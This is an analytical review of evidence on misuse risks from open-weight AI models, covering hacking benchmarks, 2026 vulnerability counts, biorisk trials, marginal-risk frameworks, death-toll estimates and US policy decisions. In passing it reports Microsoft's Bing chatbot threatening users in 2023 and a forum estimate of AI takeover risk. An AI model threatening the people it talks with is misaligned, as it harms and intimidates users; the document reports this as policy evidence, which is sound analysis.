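In August another model, GLM-5.3, seemed to close most of the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the developer, trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai says it scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, models taking CyberGym get a description of an old flaw and have to make the program crash, and Epoch AI considers the test close to its ceiling. GLM-5.3 scored below both closed models on ExploitBench. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined index.

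A lag in months is easy to misread because being six months behind means a much larger difference in ability after closed models suddenly improve, as they did in April 2026. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

The lag also doesn't measure marginal risk. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. An open model six months behind the best closed one may still be the strongest model an attacker can use without restriction. To estimate the risk it adds, researchers would have to compare it with older open models and with closed models as the public gets them.

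### What attackers did in 2026

Hacking is common enough to measure, unlike biological attacks. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of newly recorded vulnerabilities passed 100,000 in 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) adds that this was more than double the total for all of 2025, and that VulnCheck, the source of the count, thinks researchers found most of the new vulnerabilities with AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

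Even if attackers exploit the same share of vulnerabilities each year, the number they exploit doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, 100,000 vulnerabilities would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with at most 700 the year before.

Other counts show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers found a 105% rise in published vulnerabilities in a year and a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. By that measure, the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited fell by about a third. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If that pace continued, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher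 than the 2025 total.

The sources therefore differ on the share, but all of them show the number rising. They also define exploitation differently. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines several lists, recorded 674 exploited vulnerabilities over eight months, almost five times Google's figure. It does not report exploited vulnerabilities as a share of all registered ones, because more organizations are now allowed to register them. Registrations can therefore rise even if software is no less secure, which lowers the share.

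The share is also low partly because recent flaws have had less time to attract attackers, and some flaws that attackers use never reach the US government's list. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy copies of a medical records system that VulnCheck put online in November. Attackers used five newly registered flaws within a day and eight flaws in all, none of which were on the list.

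None of these numbers measures harm directly. An exploited flaw counts once whether it affects one company or a million, and a flaw that researchers find and fix before anyone exploits it still adds to the total, even though fixing it makes people safer. In July, a VulnCheck researcher quoted in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) said AI was so far helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. The data fit that view, but the number of AI-discovered vulnerabilities is growing rapidly, so even the roughly 1% that are exploited can lead to many attacks.

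The counts also don't show whether attackers used an open model, a closed one or none. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. But a Google analyst described attackers' use of language models to turn published fixes into exploits as only a possibility.

Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, wrote in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the ability people feared in Mythos, that little had changed in the month since its weights were released, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine"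 was the right word.

A month with few reported attacks is weak evidence in favor of open models, because attackers need time to adopt a model and victims may take months to notice a break-in. Lambert's comparison also depends on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in late summer, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from before Mythos Preview. The October disclosures are equally weak evidence against open models, since defenders were also finding flaws at record speed.

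Lambert mentions that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on Firefox that could steal files from a user's computer. The experiment shows that open models can already help build dangerous exploits, although an attacker would still have to reach victims. To find out whether such models increase real attacks, researchers could sort vulnerabilities by whether GLM-5.3 can exploit them and compare how quickly attackers used each kind before and after its weights were released. If attacks sped up only for the flaws it can exploit, that would be much better evidence than a yearly total of attacks, though closed models with similar abilities could still account for some of the change.

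## Reviews of the evidence and the dispute over how much proof is needed

There have been so few biological attacks that anyone deciding whether the danger justifies restricting open-weight models has to rely on experiments, expert opinion and guesses. In 2024 two groups of academics reviewed the published studies and found large gaps. Others then argued about what governments should do while those gaps remain, and a few people tried to estimate the likely death toll directly.

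### Six steps to a marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from computer security, where analysts describe the attacker before discussing defenses. They applied it to earlier studies, including the MIT hackathon on the 1918 influenza virus.

| Step | What an analysis should contain | Verdict on the hackathon paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Complete: untrained people obtaining a pandemic virus |
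| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm could happen without open models | Missing |
| 3. Existing defenses | What already prevents or limits the harm | Partial: covers scarce expertise and existing immunity, but not controls on buying materials |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, compared with the internet or closed models | Missing |
| 5. Ease of defense | How well people could counter the added risk | Missing: liability and insurance proposed, with no evidence that they would work |
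| 6. Assumptions | What the conclusion takes for granted | Missing |

Scam emails illustrate why researchers need to assess existing defenses before they estimate marginal risk. A language model can write a convincing scam email in seconds, but filters already block many such emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. The number of emails a model can produce is therefore a poor measure of how many more people would be scammed.

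The framework also identifies gaps in the hackathon study beyond the familiar complaint that it had no search-engine group. With such a group, the paper would have counted as assessing marginal risk, but it would still have lacked three other steps. Later and better trials have similar gaps. Active Site gave its novices a fully stocked laboratory, so its results can't show how much controls on buying materials would hinder an attacker.

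Kapoor and colleagues judge Gopal and colleagues harshly on their assumptions. Gopal and colleagues openly used Llama-2 as a stand-in for future models and assumed that closed models would one day have safeguards that worked. They didn't examine what would follow if those assumptions failed, which Kapoor and colleagues were looking for, but partial credit would have been fairer.

### Six incomplete studies out of seven

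Kapoor and colleagues scored seven studies, one for each type of misuse, and found all of them incomplete except the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The disinformation study had a typical gap. It showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger.

They caution that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. It just doesn't show, by itself, that open models add to the risk. Some of the seven weren't designed to show that. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, and the cybersecurity entry was the policy paper by Seger and colleagues, whose biological citations 1a3orn had already traced. With only one study per type of misuse, the result also can't show what share of the whole literature is incomplete.

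Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves, starting with the use of open models to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders had the same tools along with bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. They judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and they expected defenders to benefit from AI as well.

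That judgment depended on their explicit assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. By 2026 that assumption was no longer safe. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos, but fixes lagged far behind the flaws the model found. Because the assumption is explicit, readers can see which part of the 2024 judgment needs updating.

The other case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 before open image models became common. But users can fine-tune an open model on pictures of a particular person and then make more with little skill. There were already real victims, so Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

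Even so, they didn't conclude that limits on weights would help. They thought stopping the models' spread was generally not feasible, because the models were already public and could run on a laptop or a phone. They favored action against models tailored for this purpose and against the sites that distribute the images. A large marginal risk is therefore not enough to justify restricting weights if the restriction wouldn't work.

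Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no method for weighing risks against benefits, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also write that "open release of model weights is irreversible", but none of the framework's six steps gives a risk extra weight for that reason.

### The biology review two years later

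*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Aidan Peppin of Cohere and 12 co-authors released in December 2024, deals only with biology. Its authors include Kapoor, Bommasani, and employees of Cohere and Mistral, which both publish model weights. The review separates chatbots, which might help people find information and make plans, from specialized biological tools, which might help them design something harmful.

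Peppin and colleagues found four studies on chatbots: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI planning trials, and a test of Claude 3 that Anthropic had described only briefly. They write that all the studies with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. That description fits only OpenAI's trial. RAND's teams with chatbots scored slightly lower than its internet-only teams, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was statistically significant.

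The review concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk, though it called dismissing the possibility irresponsible. Its finding on information and planning is now out of date, because some later controlled studies have found that models help significantly. Biologists in Anthropic's 2026 planning trial did significantly better with a model than with the internet alone, and so did the novices SecureBio and Scale AI tested on hard biology questions. But Amazon's trial found no material uplift in novices' biological plans, so the effect seems to depend on the person and the task.

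The argument that information alone is not enough has held up better. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected access to information with the later stages of an attack. Active Site's laboratory trial tested part of that connection, and models did not significantly help novices complete the core tasks. Given the trial's size and the age of its models, the result moderately supports the review's view but may not hold for newer models.

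One of the review's reasons for doubt about biological tools was the expertise needed to use them. Coding agents have since lowered that barrier, at least on the software side, because they can cheaply rebuild parts of the simpler tools. The review's other reasons, such as scarce data and the difficulty of laboratory work, remain largely untested, since nobody seems to have published a trial of whether biological tools help people make anything dangerous.

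Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to analyze the whole chain, from the first idea to the release of a pathogen. No experiment can safely cover all of it, so researchers have to combine results from separate stages with estimates for the stages that nobody can test.

### Evidence before rules, or rules to get evidence

In September 2024, during the fight over a California AI safety bill, 17 academics used the idea of marginal risk to advise legislators. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They feared that laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

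They did not say how high the standard should be or which policies they considered highly committal, but a ban on publishing weights would surely be one. They favored research on marginal risk, were open to transparency requirements, and expected considerably more dangerous models in the near future. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible findings with policy responses in advance. It might specify what result in a laboratory trial would justify delaying a release. This is their most useful suggestion, because it would let people argue about the threshold before knowing whose model had crossed it.

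*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the main reply, came out five months later. Casper had also worked on the biology review. The paper argues that a high standard of proof favors risks that are easy to study and companies that disclose little. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead people, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

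Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have often tried to delay regulation by calling for more research, citing tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. They point out that five of the 17 academics who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that the article did not list. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

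Readers should have been told about those ties, but they don't settle how much evidence a law needs. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer when a doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for more evidence. In 2023 the evidence on chatbots and biological weapons was thin, and the critics were asking for experiments that nobody had run. Early research on the ozone layer is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it.

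Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States one.

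A ban on publishing weights is substantive regulation by this definition. The paper therefore supports such a ban less than its title might suggest, and it accepts that thin evidence can be a reason to wait. It clearly supports mandatory testing and reporting, but testing also becomes substantive regulation if a bad result can stop a release.

The two camps soon moved closer. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, argues that policy should also help generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts could prompt governments to speed this up. Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, also calls on governments to support attempts at scientific consensus, including consensus about what remains uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025)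 treats predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside harms that have already occurred. By mid-2025 hardly anyone in this debate opposed collecting more evidence, but the two camps had not agreed on what a developer ready to publish weights should do in the meantime.

### How sure is sure enough?

The strongest argument for acting early is specific to open weights, which nobody can take back after release. If a government delays a release by mistake, the developer can still publish later. Trials are also slow, so a government that waits for a completed trial of each open model will usually get the results after people have downloaded the model.

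Trials of closed models can give earlier warning, but there is little time to run them. Active Site took about eight months to run and publish its trial, longer than the four to seven months by which open models trailed closed ones in hacking in 2026.

How much proof a government needs also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that postponing a release for a year costs society $5 billion in lost benefits, while releasing a dangerous model costs $100 billion. Postponing is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%, which is far below scientific proof. If the dangerous model would cost only $10 billion, the chance has to be above 50%. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about the release because they estimate these costs differently.

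This calculation assumes that the delay prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, because attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, the chance has to be above 10% in the $100 billion case. Marginal risk also matters here, but as one input to the decision, and nobody has to prove it to a fixed standard beforehand.

The danger is that someone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, arguing that there are no past data to calibrate them. Biological attacks do have a history, though a short one, so the question is whether people can estimate the inputs to a risk estimate well enough for it to be useful.

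### A hundred thousand deaths a year

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year. This figure is an average over many possible futures, with no deaths in most years and an enormous toll in a few.

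The author puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". At exactly 0.1%, the calculation is:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. The author mentions that a few pandemics could be far deadlier than COVID-19 and that one attack might inspire others. Those possibilities could account for the difference, but the post does not include them in a calculation. The COVID-19 figure is also rather high. With the 15 to 20 million deaths that Luca Righetti uses in his work on the same question, the product falls to between 15,000 and 20,000.

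The 0.1% figure matters most and has the least evidence to support it. The author says it depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent, and believes that experts would give similar estimates. One reader asked where the number came from and thought it too low. Another doubted that many terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, since they rarely use the easier methods already available. The author replied that a handful of attempts would be enough to produce such a low probability. That is true, but a handful of attempts would also fit 0.01%, which gives 3,000 deaths a year, or 1%, which gives 300,000.

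The estimate also has conditions that people can easily leave out when they repeat it. It applies only to models that can significantly help amateurs. The author thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 could do so if testers drew out its full ability, and for a model with that chance, the expected toll falls from 100,000 to 35,000. The estimate also assumes that closed models have good safeguards and that no comparable open model is already available, because a second such model would add much less to the toll.

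Other defenses would lower the figure further. The author thinks much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and that leaving virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. These numbers are also guesses, but they matter for policy because a government could require DNA screening without restricting any model.

Although the author's figure sounds like an argument for a ban, the author advises people who worry mainly about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases, because open weights help outside researchers study AI safety. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, high enough that even a small reduction would outweigh the lives lost to biological attacks. A reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models. The benefit of open weights is therefore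 no better documented than the harm.

### From a laboratory result to a death toll

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, supplies the kind of calculation that the forum post lacks. He considers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He multiplies six quantities:

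annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

The table gives his estimates for the first four. Where there are two numbers, the second applies once AI has passed the thresholds he sets.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
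| O: share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, about 20%, and D is the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million. (Righetti's tables label O as the share "caught or stopped", but his text and results treat it as the share who succeed.)

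The main threshold is a trial in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus within three months. The models would also have to help people write attack plans that experts consider satisfactory. Righetti estimates that if both happen and nobody adds safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

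Multiplying the table's starting values gives a yearly risk of about 0.16%, close to Righetti's figure. Changing only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, which is what the trial would measure, raises the risk to about 0.47%. This change accounts for roughly a third of the total increase. The rest comes from assuming that AI would also help PhDs and people without science degrees, and that twice as many people without biology PhDs would want to try. These are sensible guesses, but the trial wouldn't test them.

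Righetti estimates 12,000 extra deaths a year, compared with 100,000 in the forum post. Part of the difference arises because he calls his figures expected deaths when they are medians, the middle results of many simulations. An expected value is a mean, and a few simulated catastrophes pull the mean far above the median. If his results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, his published ranges imply means about four times as high, or around 50,000 extra deaths a year.

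The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because two large differences between the estimates roughly cancel. Righetti's increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic is about nine times the 0.1 points in the forum post, but his typical epidemic kills only a twelfth as many people.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. In their median estimates, risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read his draft first, so this isn't independent confirmation. Among the specialists alone, the median number of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, with a range of 500 to 550,000 around the higher figure.

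The top of the confidence interval in Active Site's trial was a gain of about 7 points, which is below the 10-point threshold, so the models of mid-2025 apparently fell short of it. The comparison is imperfect because Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates who had eight weeks and did the tasks separately. The trial also couldn't rule out a gain of 5 points, which would still matter. By the arithmetic above, if AI raised the success rate of science graduates by that much and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would double from 0.16% to 0.32%.

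Righetti concludes that risks of this size call for targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seat belts in cars. Some of the safeguards he mentions, such as filters that run alongside a closed model, stop working once people have downloaded the weights. His estimate without safeguards therefore fits open models better, although DNA screening and filtered training data could still reduce the risk. The estimate also covers all the risk added by AI gaining this ability. The part due to a particular open release would be smaller, depending on what else attackers could already use.

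More laboratory trials would narrow the estimates of L, but Righetti considers the weakest inputs to be R, the number of people who would try, and whether the virus they made would spread. Comparing bioterrorism with rare crimes such as attempts to assassinate US presidents gave him an R of about 0.1 attempts per million people a year. Past plots involving weapons of mass destruction suggest about a tenth of that, and some forecasters gave figures as high as 100. Public records may miss most attempts. About eight cases involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti they thought the true number was more than ten a year. Tests of AI models cannot improve the estimate of R, but he suggests that government agencies with access to unpublished cases could.

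## United States federal and state decisions, 2023 to 2025

American officials made their first decisions about open weights with much less evidence than exists now. Active Site did not publish its laboratory trial until 2026, so officials had only company statements, a few small experiments and academic critiques of both. The clearest sign that a study or critique influenced a decision is a citation or a stated reason. When a decision merely agreed with the critics, lobbying, competition with China or a change of president may explain it just as well.

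### A private briefing for any senator

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could help people misuse biology (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that some steps toward causing harm required knowledge that was not available on Google or in textbooks, and that models could already fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

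He described the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a private briefing. He said the officials and researchers already briefed had all found the results disquieting. The testimony doesn't say how many people took part or whether anyone had tried to fill the same gaps with a search engine. Anthropic could have disclosed both without publishing a list of the hard steps in making a weapon, which there are good reasons to withhold.

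Amodei called his forecast a straightforward extrapolation, but the growth figures he gave are for computing. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that effective computing was growing roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. Predicting when models will supply every missing step in a biological attack also requires knowing how their biological ability rises with computing, and his testimony gives no data on that.

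The three years in his prediction ended in July 2026. In Anthropic's planning trial that year, even the best plans that biologists wrote with Claude Mythos Preview were not fully workable. He was right that models would become more helpful, but no published trial shows that they can fill in every step.

Amodei mentioned open models only briefly. He worried that even if careful companies reduced the risk, bad actors could build their own model, steal one, or repurpose an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. He asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release, but acknowledged that the science of such testing was at a very early stage.

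Reuters covered the testimony in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), which describes concern in both parties. According to *Propaganda or Science*, a policy paper by Seger and colleagues cited a newspaper article about the hearing as evidence that Claude 2 posed a significant biological risk. That article was reporting a summary of unpublished research.

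Three months after the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The order required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of open weights, but did not restrict them.

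The order's definition resembles Amodei's warning, but the resemblance doesn't show that he inspired it. Amodei mentioned that the head of RAND had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March, and Anthropic had privately briefed government officials. Amodei's testimony may well have helped put biology on the agenda, but there is no evidence of that in the order's text.

### What the researchers told NTIA

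The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The agency asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332 (NTIA, 2024).

Twenty-one people, most of them academics, sent NTIA a joint comment, which Stanford HAI (2024) published. It summarized the review that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who were among the signers, had published with others a month earlier. Citing the gaps they had found in the misuse studies, the signers said that there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation and that substantive requirements for developers should have substantial empirical support.

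They wanted the government to fund research on marginal risk and consider making companies disclose more. They also thought the best places to stop misuse might be "downstream" of the weights, for example at the sites and services that attackers have to use. They disagreed sharply with the MIT hackathon team on liability, warning that holding developers responsible for what other people do with a model could discourage open releases, because developers can't easily control that use.

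In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended monitoring the risks and being ready to act.

NTIA's report cites the paper by Kapoor and colleagues in about 15 endnotes and quotes the paper's definition of marginal risk. NTIA also reports that commenters generally agreed with using marginal risk as the framework. An endnote quotes 17 of them, at least eight of which were companies or trade groups, including Meta, Microsoft and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

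Those 17 comments aren't all independent. The endnote credits one passage to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, but it appears word for word in Stanford HAI's comment. The working group did support the idea, and AIPGWG (2024) took its definition from Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper had given academics and companies a common vocabulary within a few weeks.

### Three conditions

NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, from smaller AI models, and from other technology such as search engines. The risk also had to come from future releases that would let people do more than they already could with weights in circulation.

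Requiring all three comparisons at once can make the marginal risk much smaller. Suppose 30% of novices could complete a dangerous task with a new open model, 25% with a closed model whose refusals they had bypassed, 20% with the best existing open model, and 5% with a search engine. The new model raises the success rate by 25 percentage points over the search engine but by only 5 over the closed model, and the smaller increase is the marginal risk under NTIA's test.

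This is a reasonable way to decide whether open weights need special rules, but not whether a model is safe. NTIA warned that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because other unsafe systems exist. It applied the third condition mainly to policies that restrict weights, because such policies can do little about models people have already downloaded.

The executive order also limited what NTIA could examine. The order's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA set the cut-off at 10 billion. Evo, a biological model with about 7 billion parameters, was below the cut-off, and the open image models that people use to make child sexual abuse material were far below it. A restriction that followed the definition would therefore have missed the models used to make this material, which was the only type of misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues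 considered the evidence complete.

### What the endnotes support

The report was less careful with individual studies. On biology it cites RAND's planning exercise four times, but its endnotes cite neither of the MIT exercises nor OpenAI's trial with 100 participants. One of the RAND citations supports a cautious statement that nobody knew how much open models added to what people could learn from closed models and search engines. Another appears beside a warning that people could fine-tune open models on specialist data, which RAND had not tested.

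Soon afterwards the report states without qualification that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift over the internet. The endnote cites no uplift study and mentions Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a possible counterexample. RAND's results couldn't have supported the claim either, because they didn't rule out a modest gain. Like some of the academic critics, NTIA treated a lack of proof of uplift as proof that there was none.

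NTIA makes the opposite mistake in its hacking section. It suggests that fine-tuning existing models might help attackers, citing the University of Illinois study of 15 known flaws. That study involved no fine-tuning, and none of the eight open models it tested could exploit any of the flaws. NTIA doesn't mention Rohlf's objection that GPT-4 may have copied exploits from the web. It does cite the paper by Kapoor and colleagues to point out that attackers already had free tools and might see little reason to switch.

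Biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had a different complaint about the literature. They told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model deliberately trained on virology papers would help someone make a weapon. The hackathon had used such a model but had no comparison group. The center also noted that within a month of Evo's release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center accepted marginal risk as the right question and didn't want export controls yet, but it wanted the government to prepare them. Both sides considered the experiments inadequate but disagreed about how worried to be in the meantime.

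### Who has to prove what

NTIA's finding that the evidence was insufficient either way in practice left developers free to publish. NTIA defended this choice by arguing that limits on access would burden open development and "should require significant evidence of risk." It also argued that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to judge the danger. In a fact sheet the same day, NTIA (2024) went further and presented its recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

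The academics' argument fits this outcome, but so do several others in NTIA's report. NTIA also cites the value of open models to small companies and researchers, the long American tradition of leaving new technology alone, and possible free-speech challenges. It considers competition with China as well. Publishing American weights could help Chinese developers and weaken chip export controls, but it could also make American models the world standard. NTIA might have reached the same conclusion from any of the arguments for openness, without the marginal-risk paper.

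The paper clearly shaped NTIA's reasoning and probably made a recommendation against restrictions easier to defend, but it is much less certain that it changed the recommendation. The summary of risks and benefits in NTIA's report lists five open questions, one of them about biological and similar weapons. It doesn't rank them, so there is no way to tell how much weight NTIA gave to biology.

### Monitoring and the grid

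NTIA saw a serious weakness in its position. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after it was too late to restrict anything. NTIA therefore proposed using closed models as an early warning. The government would test the leading ones, estimate how long open models would take to catch up, and use that time to decide whether to restrict them. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway."

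Commenters disagreed about how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the start-up Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. The developer Stability AI calculated that open models had taken 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only eight to rival GPT-3.5. By 2026 the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months, which leaves little time to run a trial and pass a rule.

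NTIA also wanted standard audits, tests of some models before their weights came out, and thresholds that would trigger a response. An appendix illustrates how the thresholds might work for weapons. Evaluators would ask who could make a weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials were to get, then look up the possible responses:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
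|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | models, materials or fine-tuning | models, materials or fine-tuning | models or materials | no action |
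| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | no action | no action |

Here "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting the supplies, and "fine-tuning" means controlling which data customers can use to fine-tune closed models.

NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. It usefully treats model weights as one of several things a government could control, but it sets no threshold for how many people must succeed before a group counts as able to make a weapon, and gives no method for measuring what the same people could do without the model. In Active Site's trial, a few novices completed the core tasks with models, but about as many did so without them. An evaluator who looked only at the group with models might conclude that models enable some undergraduates to do this work. NTIA told evaluators to consider the "additional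 assistance" a model provides, which implies a baseline, but the procedure starts with red-teaming, which usually lacks one.

NTIA admitted that the federal government lacked the staff and tools for this kind of monitoring. Six months later, a new president revoked the executive order that had commissioned NTIA's report. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that open-weight models still had no agreed thresholds in 2026.

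In its last week, the Biden administration issued one rule on model weights, which required export licenses for the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights on the grounds that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, which matched NTIA's approach of comparing each model with what was already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect.

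### What SB 1047 would have required

A month after NTIA advised against restrictions, the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. No open-weight model was that large. Meta's biggest, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, a little over a third of that threshold.

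Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The state attorney general could have sued violators.

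The bill did not ban open weights. It required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled. Open developers faced a harder problem because they were also responsible for versions other people had modified, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. A developer would have had to assess what others could turn its model into, as OpenAI later tried to do with gpt-oss.

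SB 1047 also included a version of the substitution principle, excluding harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. The bill thus incorporated the critics' main point about baselines. In a lawsuit, both sides would have needed evidence about what people could find without the model, and in 2024 almost nobody had any. The exclusion covered only information, so it didn't settle what should happen if a model merely helped someone understand public information faster, which was the hackathon team's main concern.

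### The letters

Professors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote in support of the bill, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered the risks probable and serious enough to justify testing and basic precautions. Their argument relied on expert judgment and didn't depend on any of the uplift studies.

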